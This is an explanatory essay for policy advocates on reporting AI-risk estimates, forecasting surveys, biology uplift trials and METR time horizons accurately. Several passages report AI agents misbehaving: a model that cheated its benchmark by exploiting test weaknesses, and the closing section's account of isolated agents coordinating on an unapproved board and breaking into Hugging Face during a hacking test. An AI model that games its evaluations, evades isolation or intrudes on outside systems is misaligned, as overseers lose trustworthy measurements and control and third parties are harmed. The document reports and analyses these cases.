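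Counting past cases works when there are many similar ones. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) notes that cyber intrusions are also common enough for statistics. An advocate who wants CAISI to test models for hacking skills therefore has some past cases to cite.

Counting past events fails when the event in question lies far outside the record. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, gives an example from terrorism. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. titotal extended the curve to cover the whole human race and got a chance of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack would wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure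 seriously, because the curve fits data spanning three orders of magnitude, the extension covers another seven, and a slight bend could make the answer a thousand times smaller. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no comparable curve to extend.

If the parts of a causal model are well understood, people can use it to estimate the odds of a disaster that nobody has ever seen, as the asteroid searchers did. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from physics how often larger ones should happen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. But the model covers only the asteroid, and whether people would manage to deflect it is a matter of judgement.

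Nobody has such a model for AI. An analyst can multiply the chance that superintelligence arrives by the chance that it has the wrong goals and the chance that people fail to stop it, but if all three are guesses, so is the product. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver tried this method on Donald Trump's bid for the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages:

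0.5^6 ≈ 0.016, or about 2 per cent.

Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate had been far too low. According to titotal, the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate strong enough to pass one stage had a better than even chance of passing the next.

Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are therefore elicited probabilities. In a September 2026 interview, Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent a not unreasonable estimate but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

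### What people have answered

The most elaborate effort to collect estimates of these probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

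*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Estimates varied even more within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, to investigate why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call one side "concerned" and the other "skeptical". The concerned side, all experts, initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.1 per cent. An existential catastrophe includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. By the end of the project, the concerned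 side's estimate had fallen to 20 per cent and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12 per cent.

The sceptical and concerned participants found near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned side said they would worry less if it was no. Advocates seldom mention such a test when they give a p(doom), and they should, so that legislators know what to watch for.

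The third source is a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.

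*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the previous round, a survey of 2,778 researchers in which the median answer to the same question was 5 per cent. The median doubled in the latest round, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so it would be misleading to say that AI researchers' fear had doubled in a year. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled the latest answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If about two dozen of that 51 per cent had answered 5 instead, the pooled median would have been below 10.

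About nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and the most worried may have been the most eager to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. It is also unclear how much the respondents knew about this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

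### How the question changes the answer

FRI accidentally produced the best argument against taking any of these figures literally. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5 per cent for extinction from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, as titotal reports. For AI, that is a drop by a factor of

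0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

FRI changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is right. People may feel they should write at least 1 when given a percentage box, and may think of lotteries after reading an example about lightning. AI researchers are presumably harder to sway than the public, but FRI doesn't seem to have run the same test on them.

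Small changes in a question's wording can affect researchers' estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which assigned versions of the question at random, some respondents were asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI causing the same outcome in any way. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because one route to a disaster can't be likelier than all routes together. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that every median was 5 or 10 per cent and treats this as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair for the rough size of the estimate, but not for the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

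An estimate also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question before the event started. A high figure is not surprising from people who had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk. The summary "a survey at Harvard found a 50 per cent chance of doom" would be technically accurate but misleading, because it leaves out who the respondents were.

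Two groups may give the same number but mean different things by it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median estimate of 10 per cent for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a far looser definition of catastrophe and gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing one.

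| Who said about 10%, or more | Outcome | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | None |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | All humans killed | 2036 | None |
| FRI's expert panel (median) | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI advances rapidly by 2030 |
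| 272 experts, late 2025, on 18 separate risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2030 | Business as usual |

A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A press officer who calls the last row "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" and mentions extinction in the next sentence misleads people, even if both sentences are true.

Some published estimates have no date, or have a condition that gets lost. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, with no date. It also mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The date can change an estimate a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours,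 even sceptics who see little danger this century think there is a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years.

The condition is harder to specify. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody does anything. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a product that works. A researcher who answers 5 per cent may therefore be assuming that governments will act in time. If so, a senator who votes against acting because the risk is "only 5 per cent" would be relying on an estimate that assumed the government would act.

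Then there is averaging. An advocate can describe the latest AI Impacts survey as finding 10 per cent, using the median, or 18 per cent, using the mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls up. Combining groups gives even more freedom. Take the final estimates of the two sides in FRI's study, 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The ordinary average is

(20 + 0.12) / 2 ≈ 10 per cent.

The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way at any level, is

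√(0.20 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

The ordinary average is roughly half of the concerned camp's answer, and it would still be 10 per cent if the sceptics had said zero. There is no correct way to average two answers this far apart, so it is better to report both camps' answers.

FRI has itself had to correct a mistake in reporting. It asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 per cent, which FRI first presented as the probability of rapid progress. An expected share is different from a probability, so a party that expects 23 per cent of the vote does not have a 23 per cent chance of winning. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI restored the original wording after readers objected.

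Advocates may soon be tempted to cite AI models as well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The models' answers probably repeat published polls, so citing them as confirmation would count the same opinions twice.

### Are such numbers too unreliable for policy?

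Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), can't justify restrictions on AI. They reissued their essay in October 2026 because p(doom) had become so prominent. They say that if a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it owes the people who lose out reasons they can examine. In their view, forecasters can't supply those reasons because they have no similar past cases and no tested theory, so their estimates amount to hunches.

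A good track record can sometimes stand in for reasons, but they argue that it can't here. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1 per cent, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from their scores that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

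They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration. A critic could look only at the occasions when the second forecaster said 1 per cent. If 300 unrelated events each had a real 1 per cent chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so a run of 300 without one would be suspicious. But this record would be relevant only if the events resembled human extinction, and none do. The real problem is this lack of similar cases, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic of scoring.

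FRI's organisers knew about much of this beforehand. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. FRI has since scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that, if anyone used these estimates, the superforecasters' lower ones deserved more weight. The new result weakens the case for that preference, though accuracy on questions settled by mid-2025 is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction by 2100.

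Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show that one belongs among people who work on safety. Some scoring rules also give a forecaster an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages anyone unsure to guess too high.

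Their last worry is about what officials do with the number. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Someone who takes the number more seriously may put it into an expected-loss calculation. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies comes to

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths,

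which would justify almost any measure, including stopping AI development. If the real chance is 0.01 per cent, the expected toll is 800,000. Nobody has evidence that could settle which of these is closer.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement but hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and write that restrictions are "likely to increase" existential risk. That is also a claim about probability, and a critic may reasonably ask how large the increase would be. Likewise, a legislator who votes against a ban because the evidence is thin has decided that the risk is low enough to accept. If the legislator gave a number, other people could at least see what the legislator believes and how that belief changes.

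Forecasters like to cite the war in Ukraine. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that people can usefully estimate the probability of an event that many consider unique. However, the answer was known within weeks, and forecasters could compare the situation with earlier wars and troop movements.

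The other main reply is that uncertainty is not a reason for inaction, because if the figures are unreliable, the true risk could be higher than the estimates as well as lower. A commenter on the essay argued that policies should be helpful not only if the risk is negligible but also if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is why they leave out the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger.

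That principle is reasonable for a ban, but it doesn't fit every request. Giving CAISI $84 million restricts nobody, and taxpayers fund plenty of research into dangers that may turn out to be small. The principle is also less convincing if waiting for proof could make the harm irreversible, and the two sides disagree about whether it could.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a p(doom) can't justify a coercive law by itself and shouldn't go into an expected-loss calculation as if someone had measured it. But the number is still decent evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, which is a good reason to hold hearings and pay for tests. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't trying to stop advocates from using probabilities and mainly want policymakers to know that no validated method produced these ones. Advocates can tell policymakers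 this when they cite a p(doom).

Stating the beliefs behind the number also helps. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to pick out the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about, for example, how fast AI will become more capable and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. A committee can question witnesses about both of these beliefs, but it cannot do so if they only say "10 per cent".

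### Belief, plausibility and the half-seen die

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks probability is the wrong tool when ignorance matters more than chance. He proposes supplementing it with two measures from evidence theory, an established branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

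In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is the next roll to show a star?

- Belief is 1/6, because you know of only one side with a star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might also have stars.
- Probability is 1/3, if you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen.

Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is

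C / (C + N).

For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3, as expected.

He then shows that the 25 per cent that FRI's concerned group started with could reflect two very different states of mind. A person with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is like a known one-in-four gamble. A person with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing. His formula gives both a probability of 0.25, because 0.001 / 0.004 is also a quarter, but plausibility is 0.25 for the first person and 0.997 for the second. This is a useful insight because a government should probably pay for protection in the first case and for research in the second.

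The formula is less convincing than the example. It drops ignorance completely, so the second person's tiny scrap of evidence determines the whole answer. Suppose this person instead treats the unknown part as equally likely to go either way:

0.001 + 0.996 / 2 = 0.499, or about 50 per cent.

Someone who thinks unfamiliar disasters rarely happen might treat the unknown part as a 1-in-1,000 chance and get 0.2 per cent.

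| Treatment of ignorance | Half-seen die | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out (Lohn's formula) | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Split it evenly | 42% | 25% | 50% |
| Assume a 1-in-1,000 chance | 17% | 25% | 0.2% |

In a footnote, Lohn writes that ignorance is effectively a starting probability of 0.5. This seems to contradict his formula, but the two can be compatible if C and N are used only as a ratio. Starting from even odds and weighing the evidence at 1 to 3 then gives 25 per cent, however much evidence there is. A person who knows 0.4 per cent of what matters moves from 50 to 25 per cent, and so does a person who knows all of it.

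Giving even odds to any disaster we know nothing about is no better as a general rule, because anyone can invent dozens of such disasters, and they can't all have a 50 per cent chance. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and modestly gives a 5 per cent chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's is about 700 times too high. When people know almost nothing about a threat, the probability they give comes almost entirely from what they assume about the unknown, and an honest advocate should state that assumption.

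Combining several experts' estimates causes similar trouble. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32 per cent. If they represent belief that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule for combining the estimates gives 4.2 per cent. Both methods assume the experts are independent, but AI experts mostly read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

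His practical advice still holds. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An advocate can answer both questions about evidence in plain words, without the formula.

These terms could mislead the public. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers". A campaigner using the second triplet could announce that extinction is 99.7 per cent plausible, and nearly everyone would mistake this for a prediction.

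### Words instead of numbers

Some institutions avoid false precision by using words with fixed meanings. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for intelligence analysis, ties each term to a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale in its guidance to authors.

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
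| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Under Directive 203, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is "very unlikely". The term is correct, but it would reassure almost anyone, even though few people would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The scale also has no term for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, which is below its lowest range. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with events such as coups and missile tests, for which a chance below 1 per cent seldom matters.

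Readers also misunderstand the words. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers what probabilities were conveyed by sentences from an IPCC report. The answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", even when the volunteers had the IPCC's table to consult. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in samples from 24 countries. Putting the numbers next to the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 per cent)", brought people's readings closer to the official meaning.

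An advocate who uses a verbal probability scale should name the scale and give the numerical range for each word, because "unlikely" can mean a 40 per cent chance to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist.

Both institutions also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. IPCC authors rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high" according to the evidence and how far experts agree. Under the guidance, they should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them. Human extinction from AI is a good example, since the evidence is limited and experts disagree, but the harm would be total.

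### Rewriting "a 10 per cent chance of extinction"

A single article can state the details of a probability correctly in one place and wrongly in another. In September 2026 Hubinger gave his estimate for the next decade, which runs to 2036. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports this correctly in its main text, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which ends about six years earlier.

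An advocate who wants to use the 10 per cent figure in a briefing could write:

In December 2024, about 1,500 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the main version of the question, which gave no date and did not specify what governments would do to prevent the harm, was 10 per cent. Across all three versions, about half of the researchers answered less than 10 per cent, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Estimates for extinction alone are lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median for extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong track records. These are all judgements, because nobody has a tested way to calculate this risk, and our confidence in them is low. Higher estimates tend to come from people who expect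 rapid progress and failures that cannot be undone, and lower ones from people who expect slower change and time to correct mistakes.

This is much longer than the original, and a hostile reader will welcome the 0.38 per cent figure. But an opponent would have found it anyway, and the experiments on ranges suggest that giving the spread will reduce trust in the advocate only slightly. The survey's date is also necessary, because the researchers answered long before the break-ins of 2026 and might answer differently now.

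For a speech or an interview, most of this has to go. The parts to keep are the source, the wider outcome and the disagreement:

Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that AI will kill us all or permanently disempower us. AI researchers typically put it at about 10 per cent. Some good forecasters put the chance of extinction this century well below 1 per cent.

An organisation that holds the view itself shouldn't hide behind a survey. It can give its own figure, provided that it takes responsibility for it:

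> We think there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans by the end of 2036 if governments pass no new laws. This is our judgement, and other informed people's estimates range from well below 1 per cent to above 50 per cent. We would lower our estimate if, by 2030, independent evaluators had still found no AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

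The last sentence uses the test from FRI's study. If evaluators have found no such system by 2030, the organisation will have to publish a lower number.

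## Stating what tests and incidents show

An organisation that promises to change its p(doom) when test results come in has to be able to interpret those results. Tests and incidents are firmer evidence than the probabilities people give when asked, because somebody measured something or saw it happen. But a test covers only a few tasks under artificial conditions, and an incident may be unusual. Lawmakers usually hear only the conclusion and can't tell how much of it the advocate added to the evidence.

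In a policy claim, advocates should state what was measured, under which conditions and against what comparison, then what they infer about the world, and then what is still unknown. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is a set of questions about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on it and the latest AI models scored 55 to 61 per cent. Telling a committee that AI is now better at virology than virologists would go beyond this result, because the test covers only one part of virologists' work.

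| Question | Answer for the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| What did somebody measure? | Answers to 322 written questions |
| Under which conditions? | No laboratory work, and no person between the model and the question |
| Against what comparison? | About three dozen leading experts, who each took part of the test |
| What does the advocate infer? | A model could help someone whose experiment has failed |
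| What is unknown? | Whether a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the skill to follow a right one |

An opponent should be able to accept the measurement, the conditions and the comparison without accepting the inference drawn from them. What remains unknown matters a great deal here, because novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28 per cent, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Some of that gap may exist because the novices used older models.

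### The biological warning of 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out large biological attacks. His evidence was a six-month study Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. He reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that existing models could fill in some of the steps that an attacker can't learn from Google or textbooks, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a substantial risk that models would by then fill in all the missing steps, unless developers put suitable safeguards in place.

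Amodei's warning is better than most because it separates the finding from the projection, gives a date and states a condition. But a senator could not check it, because Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level" and offered private briefings. He had a good reason to withhold details, since attackers would like to know which steps a model gets right, but he could still have said how many steps the experts tested and how often the models got them right.

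Fox News quoted a sentence from the hearing that contains the same extrapolation without the condition about safeguards. The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) also includes the claim that the risk "could cause human extinction". But the written testimony listed extinction under long-term risks from AI systems that act on their own, and bioweapons under medium-term risks from people who misuse AI.

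Two years later, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of the claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the conditions were fairly close to Amodei's case of missing safeguards.

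Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which instructions to follow. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used a relatively safe virus that can't replicate by itself.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). In a companion study, experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and whose staff included one of the trial's researchers, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the trial.

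The result counts against the early end of Amodei's forecast, since in the summer of 2025 the models did not supply everything a novice needed. It doesn't settle whether he was right about the later end, July 2026. By then the leading companies had also added safeguards, so we can't simply call the forecast right or wrong.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "safe"

A lobbyist who opposes mandatory testing would mislead the same subcommittee by saying that a randomised trial found AI to be no help to bioterrorists. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large. When researchers report no significant difference, they mean that they can't tell the result from chance. With only nine successes among 153 people, the researchers in this trial could hardly have told the two apart. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without,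 the order of the two groups would have reversed. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, makes the same point about one or two lucky participants.

Hong and colleagues also calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. They had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the tasks were harder than they expected.

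The partial results mostly favour the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 per cent probability that it helps at all.

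An advocate can fairly say that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and probably did not triple their success rate at a typical task. "AI makes novices 40 per cent better at making viruses" is not a fair summary. The interval includes the possibility that the models made things slightly worse, and the 1.42 is for one typical task. For all three core tasks together, the same analysis gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6 per cent who succeeded without models, this comes to

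6.6 × 1.32 ≈ 8.7 per cent,

with a range from under 5 to over 15 per cent. Legislators should hear these rates as well as the multiplier, because "1.3 times as likely" sounds the same whether the starting point is 6 per cent or 60.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a larger multiplier in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These tasks took place entirely on computers, while Hong and colleagues counted living cells and checked DNA. The two results are compatible, but a briefing that quotes only one will give the wrong impression.

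The trial was also out of date almost at once, as METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. A reanalysis published in November 2026 suggests that the models' age mattered more than it first appeared. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people with models asked for the right pieces of DNA for the assembly task, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to build the DNA correctly, which suggested that lack of practical skill was the main obstacle.

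Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as

12 / 29 ≈ 41 per cent.

A person can choose the pieces at a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about the choice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41 per cent is an upper figure, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But if bad advice caused much of the failure, newer models could help much more. This is still a prediction, because it comes from reading old notebooks rather than running a new trial.

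The study's conditions limit what its result shows about a real attack. Participants had a laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set up equipment, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they were novices who worked alone for 156 hours, and a trained team with more time might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

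A fair account for a committee could read:

> In a 2025 trial, novices tried to complete laboratory tasks that simulate making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models succeeded, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. The researchers estimate that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Newer models give better advice, and we know of no similar trial of them. We infer that the danger from novices was limited in 2025 and may be growing, and we ask for money to repeat the trial.

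The warnings have not changed much. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he worries that many malicious people of average ability could rent a powerful AI, and that sooner or later one of them would kill millions. That claim depends both on how many such people there are, which no laboratory trial can measure, and on what they could learn from the models.

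### Sixteen hours, or 270

METR also publishes "time horizons", which lawmakers will probably see in a steep graph. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly software problems.

In May 2026 METR gave a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16 hours is how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish them much sooner. People easily mistake it for the time the model can work without supervision, and they may also miss that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

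"At least" means that the model has reached the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably, which METR puts at 16 hours. Readers can also mistake the phrase for a guaranteed minimum, but the interval goes down to 8.5 hours. The interval's width matters to anyone who uses the graph to predict dates, because if horizons double every four months, roughly the pace Anthropic reported in June 2026, going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes about eleven months.

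METR's June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how one treats the runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test to get a passing score. The time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not regard these figures as robust, and only the lowest is within the range that its tasks can measure well.

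To measure how much honest work the model can do, cheating should count as failure, so 11.3 hours is the most sensible of the three figures. But an advocate who gave only that figure would leave out the most worrying result, that the model cheated often enough to change its score more than twentyfold.

| Result | Misleading | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | "AI can now work alone for at least 16 hours." | "METR estimates that this model completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours. The plausible range is 8.5 to 55 hours, and the test can't measure much beyond 16." |
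| GPT-5.6 Sol | "AI can now do jobs that take a person 270 hours." | "METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 if it counts as success. The model exploited weaknesses in the test, so its score is a poor guide to its ability." |

A sceptic could mislead with the same numbers by comparing 11.3 hours with the earlier 16 and claiming that progress had stopped. METR's interval for the earlier model includes 11.3, so the comparison does not show that progress stopped.

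None of these figures estimates the size of a threat. A longer time horizon on software tasks makes it more plausible that a model could run a cyberattack or do AI research by itself, but an advocate who draws that conclusion has to argue for it. The advocate should name the harmful task and say how closely it resembles the tasks in the test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports on 26 August.

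METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Because these findings come from records, advocates can state them as facts and attribute them to METR.

METR's investigators thought the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This is an inference, though a well-informed one, so a briefing should introduce it with "METR's investigators think". "Want" is used loosely here to describe a pattern in what the agents wrote and did, and people disagree about whether there is anything more behind it.

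Commentators read the same events differently. Coxon called them a "warning shot". Big Technology calls them a "glimpse" of what many AI developers fear, a system smarter than people that treats them as an obstacle, and asks what could happen once such systems have robots and not just websites. It says these fears are speculation for now.

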